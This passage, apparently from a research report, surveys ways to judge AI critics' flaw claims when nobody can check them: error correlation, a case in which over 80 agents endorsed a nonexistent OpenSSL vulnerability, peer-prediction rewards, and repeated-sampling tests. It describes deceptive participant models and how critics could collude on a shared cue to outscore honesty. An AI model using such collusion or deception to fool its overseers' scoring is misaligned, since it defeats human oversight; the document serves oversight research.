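An overall error correlation reflects both the real flaws that critics miss together and the invented ones that they report together. Only the second kind of mistake makes agreement on a reported flaw misleading. In their study of shared error, Gorbett and colleagues used a measure closer to this second kind, called false agreement, which is the share of false claims that two models both accept. Applied to flaw claims, it would be the share of invented flaws that two critics both endorse.

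If the models accept a fraction *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between these errors is *ρ*, then

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that two independent models would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If the error rates are 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of the false claims. If the less accurate model also made every error the more accurate one made, they would both accept 5%, ten times as many. At a correlation of 0.3, close to the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, they would both accept about 2.5%.

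The likelihood ratio of a joint report varies just as widely. If the same two critics both endorse 60% of real flaws, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 120 when their errors are independent and 12 when their errors overlap completely. In the second case, the less accurate critic contributes nothing because it endorses every invented flaw that the better critic endorses.

Finding *ρ* requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without that knowledge. They ask each model separately about two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever statement is false. The rate at which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement,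 and the researchers call it the consistency floor.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, they also accept the true statement, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, they accept the false statement and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and it looks exactly like two models agreeing on the truth.

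No analysis of the verdicts can reveal shared flips. When both models accept the first statement in a pair and reject the second, they are both right if the first is true and share a flip if the second is true, but their verdicts are the same in either case. Without further assumptions, false agreement could therefore be as low as the floor or as high as the rate at which the models accept the same statement, true or false.

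On step 212, this method would catch only critics that contradict themselves about independence. Nine critics that consistently answer "not independent" would have a floor of zero, whether they were right or wrong.

This limits the method most for the best critics, because training a model to answer consistently removes the contradictions but can leave the flips. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets with known answers. After they corrected for some models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30–78% of the false agreement between the models' stated answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the floor could certify only 2–11%.

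The researchers also tested the common advice to pair models from different families. They used probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing across families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

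The benefit is so small because, under the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest comes from the models' individual error rates, which choosing models from different families does not improve. Some of the models from other families were less accurate, which canceled the gain. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family. A team could look for a good pair by measuring accuracy and overlap on claims with known answers, but it would have to assume that the overlap is similar on claims nobody can check.

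Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out the shared errors among claims that both models accepted. The detector ranked a shared error above a correctly accepted claim 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 64% of the time on other datasets. Using both models' activations worked no better than using one model's.

### Eighty agents and one test

Several critics can agree on a flaw that does not exist. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long campaign in which AI agents looked for flaws in widely used software and technical standards. More than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, an encryption library, and endorsed a report of a serious vulnerability that did not exist. All ten of the agents assigned to review the report confirmed it. Some of the agents had been instructed to try to refute such findings.

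All of the agents had assumed that whenever a message passed an early check, the library had recovered the correct encryption key. That is true of genuine messages, but the report concerned altered ones. For those, the key would be wrong, and a later check would reject the message like any other bad one. The agents' reasoning from that assumption was plausible, so rechecking it did not expose the mistake.

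The mistake came to light when another instance, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled the library and ran three test cases. Two of them gave identical results, though they should have differed if the vulnerability existed. More agents would probably not have helped. If their errors were only as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, 80 agents would be worth about 2.5 independent votes, compared with 2.2 for nine. Agents built on closely related models may well be worth fewer.

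Agents also misled Agarwal by unanimously rejecting a report of a real flaw in an image-processing library because the flaw seemed impractical to trigger. An agent with a different assignment then showed that it was practical, and the flaw became a publicly recorded vulnerability. In a third project, three agents misread the same passage of a specification in the same way, and a reviewer that had not seen their discussion caught the error.

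These cases show that a large group of critics can agree on a detailed, technical and false report. They don't show how often unanimous critics are wrong, because one person ran the campaign and changed its methods along the way, and nobody counted the unanimous endorsements that were correct. The OpenSSL report could be settled by running the library. Step 212 has no such test, so a similar mistake there would go uncorrected.

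### Where agreement and diversity do help

Agreement is good evidence in some tasks. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used seven models with three prompts each to check labels for 12,726 products. The 21 combinations judged whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as the color silver. Their average error correlation was 0.36, so by Kohli's formula they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote was still more accurate than any single combination, and an expert who audited 100 of the labels on which all 21 agreed found none wrong.

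With no errors in 100 labels, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, but that is much lower than the 9.1% in Kohli's main test. The effective number of votes was similar in the two studies, so a team can't use it alone to decide how far to trust a unanimous verdict. That also depends on the task. Checking whether a description mentions a color is easy, and the audited labels had also matched the label that the product text was written to fit. About 93% of those original labels were right before any model voted. A likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a probability of 93% to 98%, but would raise the 30% in the step 212 example only to 63%.

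Mixing model families also helped. Three models from different families, each with one prompt, were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. In Agarwal's work on libfuse, a library for building file systems, agents from one family reviewed the code first. A model from another family then found three bugs they had missed and errors in 3 of the 19 fixes they had approved.

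The second family's disagreement was useful on libfuse because each objection pointed to something in the code that somebody could examine. Critics with partly different blind spots therefore help in searching for flaws, even when their errors overlap too much for their votes to count as independent. For step 212, a critic who disagreed might point the team to a definition that settles the question, whereas a tenth critic repeating the report would give the team nothing new to examine.

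Agreement can also filter out some invented flaws. If critics guess independently, their guesses will rarely coincide, so a flaw that several of them report separately is less likely to be a stray guess. This filter fails when critics tend to make the same guess, when a misleading passage leads them to the same sincere error, or when similar training has taught them to make the same convincing objection even though they know it is false.

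Statistical methods can partly correct for biases that critics share. CARE, which Zhao and colleagues developed for judges with shared biases, separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden influences that affect many judges at once. It then discounts every influence except the one it treats as quality. In a set of peer reviews, one of the hidden influences correlated with review length at about 0.49. One version or another of CARE was the most accurate method on five of six tests in which judges classified or compared texts.

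However, on one of those tests, one version was right 70% of the time and the other 54%, compared with 63% for a simple majority vote. A team without labels would have trouble knowing which to use. Kohli, whose experiments did not include CARE, argues that methods like it cannot create independent opinions that the judges don't have. Both positions can be right, because CARE can discount a preference for long reports if some critics have it more strongly than others, but it cannot correct a misreading of step 212 that all nine critics share equally.

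### What could "independently trained" mean?

The evidence gives little support for treating critics as independent just because different companies built them. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven companies reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

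Separate companies can still train their models on much the same public text, with similar methods and human raters who have similar preferences. They can also train them on the output of the same older model. Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking a Google model to one from the company Writer, but they found that the two models chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

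Using critics with different architectures may not be enough either. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that models with an alternative architecture did not clearly break the trend toward similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this later stage of training makes models more alike. Rewarding critics for agreeing could be another cause of shared mistakes.

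Software engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. They hoped to improve reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program from one specification, but, as Agarwal notes, experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

Critics' independence, then, has to be defined by how their errors behave on a particular kind of claim. Two critics are independent about claims like the one concerning step 212 if one critic's endorsement doesn't make the other's more likely when we consider only invented flaws of that kind, or only real ones. Separate data, methods and teachers would make this more plausible, and smaller reductions in overlap would help somewhat. Kohli calculates that halving the average error correlation to 0.20 would raise the number of effective votes from nine judges from 2.2 to 3.5.

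Even critics whose training had nothing in common would still read the same argument. The team can reduce this dependence by giving them different material. Agarwal gave some reviewers the claim without its reasoning, so that a persuasive explanation would not sway them. For step 212, the team could give one critic the earlier definitions, but not the step or the report about it, and ask how the two sources of error are related. If that critic also concluded that the sources are not independent, the wording of step 212 could not be the reason, although a misleading definition still could.

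## Can critics be rewarded for honesty when nobody can check them?

A developer can count or weight critics' reports, but one who trains the critics can also change their incentives. Rewarding critics based on human ratings is risky when the raters cannot check the flaw. Economists have studied a similar problem in product reviews and peer grading, where nobody can verify an individual opinion. Under their solution, called peer prediction, each person's reward depends on what other people report.

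### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest approach would reward a critic whenever another critic gives the same verdict. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains how this can discourage honesty, using the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a buyer rewarded for matching the next report does better by hiding the complaint.

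In their numerical example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of raters and a bad one pleases 45%. A rater who dislikes the product should conclude it is probably bad, but the next rater still has a 54% chance of liking it, so the first rater is more likely to match the next by lying. Critics would have the same reason not to report subtle flaws. If only 40% of other critics would notice a real flaw, a critic that finds it is more likely to match another critic by leaving it out.

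Miller and colleagues instead reward a rater for how well their report predicts the next rater's report. The organizer uses the first rater's report to calculate how likely the next rater is to like the product, which is 71% after a favorable report and 54% after an unfavorable one. The first rater's score is the logarithm of the probability this prediction gave to the next rater's report. On average, the score is highest when the prediction matches the first rater's own belief. A rater who dislikes the product believes the next rater has a 54% chance of liking it, and an honest report leads the organizer to the same figure. That rater can expect a score of −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for lying.

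### An example with two critics

Suppose critics A and B judge many claimed flaws, and each reports 30% of them as real. In their past reports, when A reported a flaw as real, B did too 60% of the time. A's report therefore raises the predicted chance that B will report the flaw as real from 0.3 to 0.6. If B does, A earns ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. If B does not, A earns ln(0.4/0.7), or about −0.56, because A's report had lowered the predicted chance of that outcome from 0.7 to 0.4.

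Dividing by the starting probability gives a score of zero to any report that doesn't change the prediction. The division doesn't affect which report scores highest, since A cannot influence the starting probability. The same figures imply that B reports 17% of the flaws that A rejects, which gives the remaining scores.

| A's verdict | A's score if B reports the flaw | A's score if B does not |
|---|---|---|
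| Flaw | 0.69 | −0.56 |
| No flaw | −0.56 | 0.17 |

If B is honest and A believes the flaw is real, A's expected reward is 0.19 for reporting it and −0.27 for denying it. If A believes there is no flaw, its expected reward is −0.34 for inventing one and 0.04 for saying so. Honesty also has the higher expected reward when flaws are subtle. Suppose each critic reports only 10% of flaws, and A's report raises the chance that B reports the flaw from 10% to 40%. A's expected reward is then 0.31 for reporting the flaw and −0.14 for staying silent, even though B probably won't report it.

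Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting can be made a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. For this to work, each possible observation must lead a rater to a different prediction about another rater's report. The organizer must also know how the raters' reports are related, but can estimate this from past reports without knowing which were correct.

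A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how strongly a critic suspects a flaw. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies raters whose judgments are finer than their reports allow, and who report "high" only if their judgment exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7. A given threshold is an equilibrium only under certain conditions. If a developer told critics to report any flaw they considered at least 70% likely, the critics might therefore get a higher reward by using a different cutoff.

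### When a minority knows better

Another method, Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), asks each person to give an answer and estimate what share of the others will give each possible answer. The organizer therefore doesn't need to know in advance how people's answers are related. The method rewards accurate estimates, and it scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. If every critic predicts that 20% will report a flaw and 40% do, each critic that reported it earns ln 2 for that answer.

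The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do. Someone who expects the group to underestimate how common their opinion is can expect to earn the most by stating it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown note in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that the original version guarantees an honest equilibrium only for an infinitely large group. Later versions work with as few as three people.

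The same comparison can help a team choose an answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than its actual share, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

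Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The art questions most resemble a search for rare flaws. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to rate a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

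To apply the rule to step 212, the team would ask each of its nine critics whether the flaw is real and what share of critics will say it is. Suppose six critics report the flaw and predict that 90% will do so. The other three have noticed a definition that makes the two sources of error independent. They deny the flaw but expect most critics to miss the definition, so they predict that 80% will report the flaw. On average, the critics predict that 87% will report it, but only 67% do, so "no flaw" is surprisingly popular.

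This works only because some critics know about the definition and can predict that others will miss it. If all nine misread it, they will all report the flaw and expect the others to do the same, and the rule will either select their wrong answer or detect no surprise. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits misleading evidence may be wrong.

Informed minorities may be common among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. But some of those models may have guessed luckily, and the rule can't identify a lucky guess. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the rule to language models by using the joint pattern of their answers to estimate how often each model would give a particular answer. Models then don't have to predict one another,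 but an estimate based on past answers leaves out what an informed critic knows about the trap in this question.

### Training language models with peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction both to evaluate language models and to train them. Several participant models answer the same question. For each pair of participants, one is the source, whose answer earns the score, and the other is the target. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer. The source's score is

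log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

This is the formula from the example with two critics. Participants take turns in both roles, and their scores add up across all pairs and experts. The expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question. The researchers then measure the probability it assigns to the target's exact words, rather than having it decide which answer is right.

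Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the participants' private answers are related. If everyone is honest, no participant can gain by replacing its private answer with another one, and no other equilibrium pays any participant more. The second theorem drops this assumption but requires large groups of participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population and do not differ too much. It shows only that honesty is approximately an equilibrium with high probability, not that it pays better than every other equilibrium.

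For the training experiment, the researchers used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They told one copy to give false but convincing answers, and the other three were honest. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 on subjects such as mathematics, science and law. The answers were known, but the researchers used them only to measure accuracy. None of the questions involved finding a flaw in someone else's work.

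The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge model. The result shows that a weak model can supply a useful reward when most participants are honest and the questions resemble exam questions.

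In further tests, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones, using participants with 2 to 27 billion parameters and experts with 0.135 to 7 billion. The scores separated them better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times its size. A model asked to judge the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. The researchers suggest that the scores work better with a weaker expert because it has to rely on the source, so a misleading source does it more harm, whereas a strong expert can work out the answer alone. They found a similar trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

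Scores that detect deception do not always correlate with correctness. In a separate test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers. A developer who did this for critics would be relying on labels from flaws that can be checked.

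The researchers also tested pairs of one honest and one deceptive version of the same model. The honest version scored higher on 44–81% of questions, depending on the models. The theorems cannot explain these higher scores. If each participant is scored only against the other, an expert with consistent probabilities must give both the same score, because each answer makes the other more likely by the same factor. Any difference must come from inconsistencies in the expert's predictions, which are not guaranteed to favor honesty.

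### When a shared cue pays better than the truth

Both theorems show when a participant should report its private answer, but neither requires that answer to be correct. If all nine critics misread a definition and sincerely believe that step 212 is flawed, their honest reports will predict one another well and earn high scores. Peer prediction can discourage critics from lying or from making guesses that other critics are unlikely to make, but it gives a critic no reason to abandon a sincere error that the others share.

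Critics may also find it easier to report something other than their beliefs. Suppose A and B ignore the argument and follow the misleading cue from earlier, reporting a flaw in the 30% of claims that mention an unstated assumption, whether or not the flaw is real. The table compares the average score per claim when both critics are honest, when both follow the cue, and when both report every flaw.

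| What both critics do | Score with the original predictions | Score with updated predictions | Agreement minus chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report their own judgment | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Follow the shared cue | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Report every flaw | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer keeps the original predictions, which assume that a report from A means a 60% chance of a report from B, reporting every flaw earns the most, at ln 2 per report. If the developer updates the predictions to fit the critics' new behavior, reporting every flaw earns nothing, because B's report is already certain. Following the cue then earns almost seven times as much as honesty, because A's verdict predicts B's perfectly.

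Honesty and cue-following are both equilibria in this example. With updated predictions, a critic that switched alone would earn nothing, because its reports would no longer help predict the other critic's. It would lose 0.09 per claim by abandoning honesty and 0.61 by abandoning the cue. Critics that start out honest might stay honest, but critics that follow a cue would have no reason to stop. Training several copies of one model together could change them all at once, in which case the loss from switching alone might not keep them honest.

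Qiu and colleagues found that, with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when they were a minority, but higher when they made up half or more of the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants generally still scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The researchers list collusion among their method's unsolved problems.

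Gao and colleagues proved that the problem with cues is general. For any scheme that uses only participants' reports and requires no knowledge of how their observations are related, there are situations in which honest reporting is not the best equilibrium for everyone. The proof considers two kinds of information that participants could report. If reporting one kind earns more, that kind might be the irrelevant one, and the reports don't show which is which. When the useful information takes effort to obtain and the cue takes none, there are situations in which every participant does better by following the cue. Students grading essays, for example, could coordinate on length or grammar instead of reading carefully.

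Qiu and colleagues' first theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that participants can base their reports only on their private answers. The theorem also allows other strategies to tie with honesty. If every critic reversed its verdict and the expert learned the reversed pattern, the critics would earn exactly what honest critics earn.

High scores show that critics are responding to something in common. According to *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026), each of two reports carries at least as much information about the task as the two reports share. But the task includes the wording of step 212, so critics who react only to that wording can share information, and score high, without learning anything about the flaw.

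### How far can a developer prevent this?

A diverse group of critics makes some cues harder to use. If only one family of models responds to a phrase, following it will not help a critic predict the reports of other families. Qiu and colleagues found similar trends with participants from three model families, and also when half the participants were deceptive, so their results did not depend entirely on similar models forming an honest majority. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and any of them can notice a cue in the document they are all reading.

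Scoring critics across many claims can remove the reward for giving the same verdict every time. One type of scheme, used in the last column of the table, subtracts the agreement that the critics' overall reporting rates would produce by chance. Two critics that report every flaw always agree, but they would also do so by chance, so they score zero. Critics that both follow the cue are still rewarded, because the cue is present in some claims and absent from others. They agree on every claim, compared with 58% by chance, and score 0.42, while honest critics score only 0.18.

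Making coordination harder may help when people would have to arrange their collusion. Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until everyone has reported before randomly choosing which reports to compare, and balancing the payments so that the group as a whole cannot gain by colluding. But critics that share a habit from training don't need to arrange anything, and random matching won't disrupt a cue they all follow. Balanced payments remove the extra reward for following the cue, though following it would still save the critics the work of checking hundreds of pages.

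A developer who knows about a cue can try to account for it. Miller and colleagues recommend asking raters separately about each feature that might help predict another person's report, such as a restaurant's food, decor and service. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes easily noticed cues as a potentially very strong objection to peer prediction. It also describes a related scheme by Kong and Schoenebeck, which assumes that careful participants can also see what careless ones see, and pays them for predicting the careless reports as well.

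For step 212, the developer could record whether each claim mentions an unstated assumption, use that fact to predict B's report, and reward A only for improving the prediction. A would then earn nothing for merely following the cue. But the developer would have to do this for every cue that critics might share, including any that nobody had noticed.

Gao and colleagues conclude that an organizer who can check some of the work should reward agreement with a trusted evaluator on the items that evaluator has examined, and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Under fairly mild assumptions, this needs no more checks than combining checks with any of the peer prediction schemes they examined. Because the fixed payment doesn't depend on what others report, the checks don't also have to outweigh each participant's incentive to go along with the group, as they do under peer prediction.

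This argument assumes that the evaluator might check any item. If critics could recognize claims that nobody can ever check, such as the one about step 212, they would know that they would receive the fixed payment for those claims whatever they reported. Spot checks would then reward honesty about checkable flaws but give critics no reason to be honest about the others.

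## Do invented flaw claims change when the question is rephrased?

Voting and peer prediction compare several critics, but a team can also question one critic repeatedly. A model tends to give the same answer every time when it has learned a fact, but its answers may vary when it is making something up. If a critic reported the flaw in step 212 once and never again, the team would have some reason to suspect the critic had guessed.

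### Measuring how much the answers vary

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this variation to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model given the same instructions each time sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes names a similar but incorrect protein.

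Their method samples several answers, usually ten, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" do when the question is about France's capital. Another language model judges whether they do. The final step measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all differ. This simpler version of the method performs about as well as the full version, which also uses the probabilities the model gave to its answers.

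Suppose a team asks a critic ten times for the most serious flaw in an argument. Eight answers name the assumption in step 212, and the remaining two name two other flaws once each. The semantic entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.64. For another argument, the ten answers name six different flaws. One flaw appears three times, two appear twice and three appear once, which gives an entropy of 1.70. By this measure, the critic would be much less certain about the second argument.

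But the second argument might contain six real flaws, with the critic picking a different one each time. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested biographies written by GPT-4, because a regenerated sentence might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. They solved it by splitting each biography into separate claims, having a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampling new answers to those questions. A team could ask the critic how the two sources of error in step 212 are related, instead of asking what is wrong with the argument.

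Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring variation in wording instead of meaning gave 0.69. The questions covered trivia, science and simple arithmetic, and all had known answers.

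Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address errors a model learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies told for a reward. Applied to critics, the method can therefore detect guesses but not sincere errors or deliberate lies.

### Four ways to ask again

Measuring semantic entropy involves asking a model exactly the same question several times. A team can also change the wording, the framing or the question itself, and a model that repeats a claim after one of these changes may drop it after another.

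| Test | What the team changes | Example for step 212 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing except the model's random choices | Ask ten times whether the two sources of error are independent |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the request | Ask whether step 212 is right to treat them as independent |
| Framing | What the critic hears about the work | Mention that specialists approved the argument, or that they found a serious error |
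| Logical consistency | The question, so that the answers constrain one another | Ask separately whether the earlier definition makes the sources independent |

Repairing the alleged flaw and asking again is different, because it changes the work and so amounts to a partial check.

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) at Snyk, a company that sells a tool for finding security flaws, tried repeated sampling on actual flaw claims in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They had Claude models in five configurations review ten small JavaScript projects, five times each, and compared the reports with a list of flaws from Snyk's own tool. Of the 158 distinct reports that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five runs, compared with only 22 of the 161 that did not match. Eighty of the unmatched reports appeared just once.

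If every matched report were real and every unmatched one invented, appearing in all five runs would have a likelihood ratio of about 6, which would raise a 30% probability that a flaw is real to 73%. The true ratio is probably lower. Some unmatched reports were real, and the comparison favored matched reports. A matched report counted as repeated if it named the right type of vulnerability, while an unmatched report had to recur at the same line.

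The ratio also differed greatly between configurations:

| Configuration | Unmatched reports | Matched reports in all five runs | Unmatched reports in all five runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 60 | 80.6% | 8.3% | 9.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 54 | 80.6% | 9.3% | 8.7 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 36 | 74.3% | 16.7% | 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 6 | 96.2% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 5 | 100% | 60.0% | 1.7 |

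The two configurations with the fewest unmatched reports repeated at least half of them every time. This result rests on only 11 reports, but it suggests that repetition may be least informative for critics that rarely make stray guesses.

Two of the reports show that an invented flaw can appear as consistently across runs as a real one. In one project, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and returned an empty list. In another, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw, and Tal and colleagues concluded that it was probably real and that Snyk's tool had missed it.

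Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found even more stable verdicts on code that describes computer chips. Twelve models judged 114 correct modules and 114 faulty ones without running them. Together, they rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. Many of the false rejections relied on misapplied rules of the programming language or on requirements that weren't in the specification. When three of the models judged each module five times, 93–94% of the modules received five identical verdicts. Majority voting never improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it by up to 1.3 points.

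A verdict can stay the same when a prompt is repeated but change when the prompt is reworded. Mahmud improved the accuracy of three models by an average of 8 points just by asking for the reason before the verdict. In *Review Arcade* (2026), AI models scored scientific papers, and their average error varied by only about 0.02 between repeated runs but by up to 0.25 between differently worded prompts. These averages hid some changes in individual scores. For four of the models, three identical runs produced more than one score for 40.5% of papers.

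In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether paraphrasing a question changed models' forecasts, which nobody could grade until the outcomes were known. They wrote three paraphrases of each of 104 questions. GPT-4's probabilities for the same event differed by more than 0.2 on 12.5% of the questions, and GPT-3.5's on 30.8%. Asking an identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many large differences, so the wording caused most of the large differences between paraphrases.

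A paraphrase could therefore expose a critic that objects to step 212 only because a phrase in the request prompts it to. But the paraphrase must keep the original meaning. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand, a check that is harder for a team that does not fully understand the argument.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested whether the framing of a request affects how many vulnerabilities models find in code. Every model found more under negative framing than under positive framing, and the pattern held for every type of vulnerability. Under positive framing, models missed some obvious vulnerabilities. So if a critic withdraws its claim about step 212 after hearing that specialists approved the argument, the team can't conclude that the flaw is invented, because the critic might have dropped a real one.

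Changing a neutral description of the task can also affect how many flaws a model invents. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model review scientific programs that solve a larger problem one step at a time. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 87.7% of faulty programs and 68.7% of correct ones at least once in eight readings. Some of its objections were that a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions focused on the step, it flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag rose from 1.3 to 2.0 for the same programs. The model reported many fewer invented flaws, but it also missed some real ones it had caught before.

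Answers that contradict each other cannot all be right, even if nobody can check any one of them. Fluri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. Leela's evaluation still changed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In each of these cases, at least one of its evaluations must have been badly wrong.

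Language models failed similar tests more often. On 10.9% of questions, GPT-4's probabilities that an event would and would not happen added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5 denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

Consistency tests might also help detect deliberate lies if, as Fluri and colleagues suggest, it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. To stay consistent, a critic that falsely denied that the errors in step 212 are independent would also have to lie about the earlier definition and the later steps that depend on it. But the researchers did not test this idea, and they warn that passing simple consistency tests is no reason for complete trust. Two critics can also make the same mistake consistently, which the consistency floor misses.

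### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that do not vary. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and then sampled 15 more with some randomness. If the first answer was wrong and all the others meant the same thing, they called that answer a self-consistent error.

Among nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters tested on trivia and science questions, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. If critics follow the same pattern, better models will make fewer of the mistakes that repeated sampling can detect, and a larger share of their invented flaws will be consistent across samples.

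Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 when the errors varied between samples, but only 0.36–0.54 when they were self-consistent. The lower scores follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. Answers that never vary have almost no entropy, so they look at least as trustworthy as correct answers, some of which do vary. But *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar weakness without selecting errors for consistency. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, because models often repeated the misconceptions confidently.

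Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that two models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, because Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model answered correctly and used free-text answers, which can be wrong in many ways. A second critic may catch an error that the first would keep repeating, unless both are misled by the same passage.

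Newer models that reason before answering may be more likely to repeat their mistakes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, comparing each model's answers with and without written reasoning to rule out differences in size or training. In all ten comparisons, reasoning increased the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would be identical. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, that chance rose from 30% to 49%.

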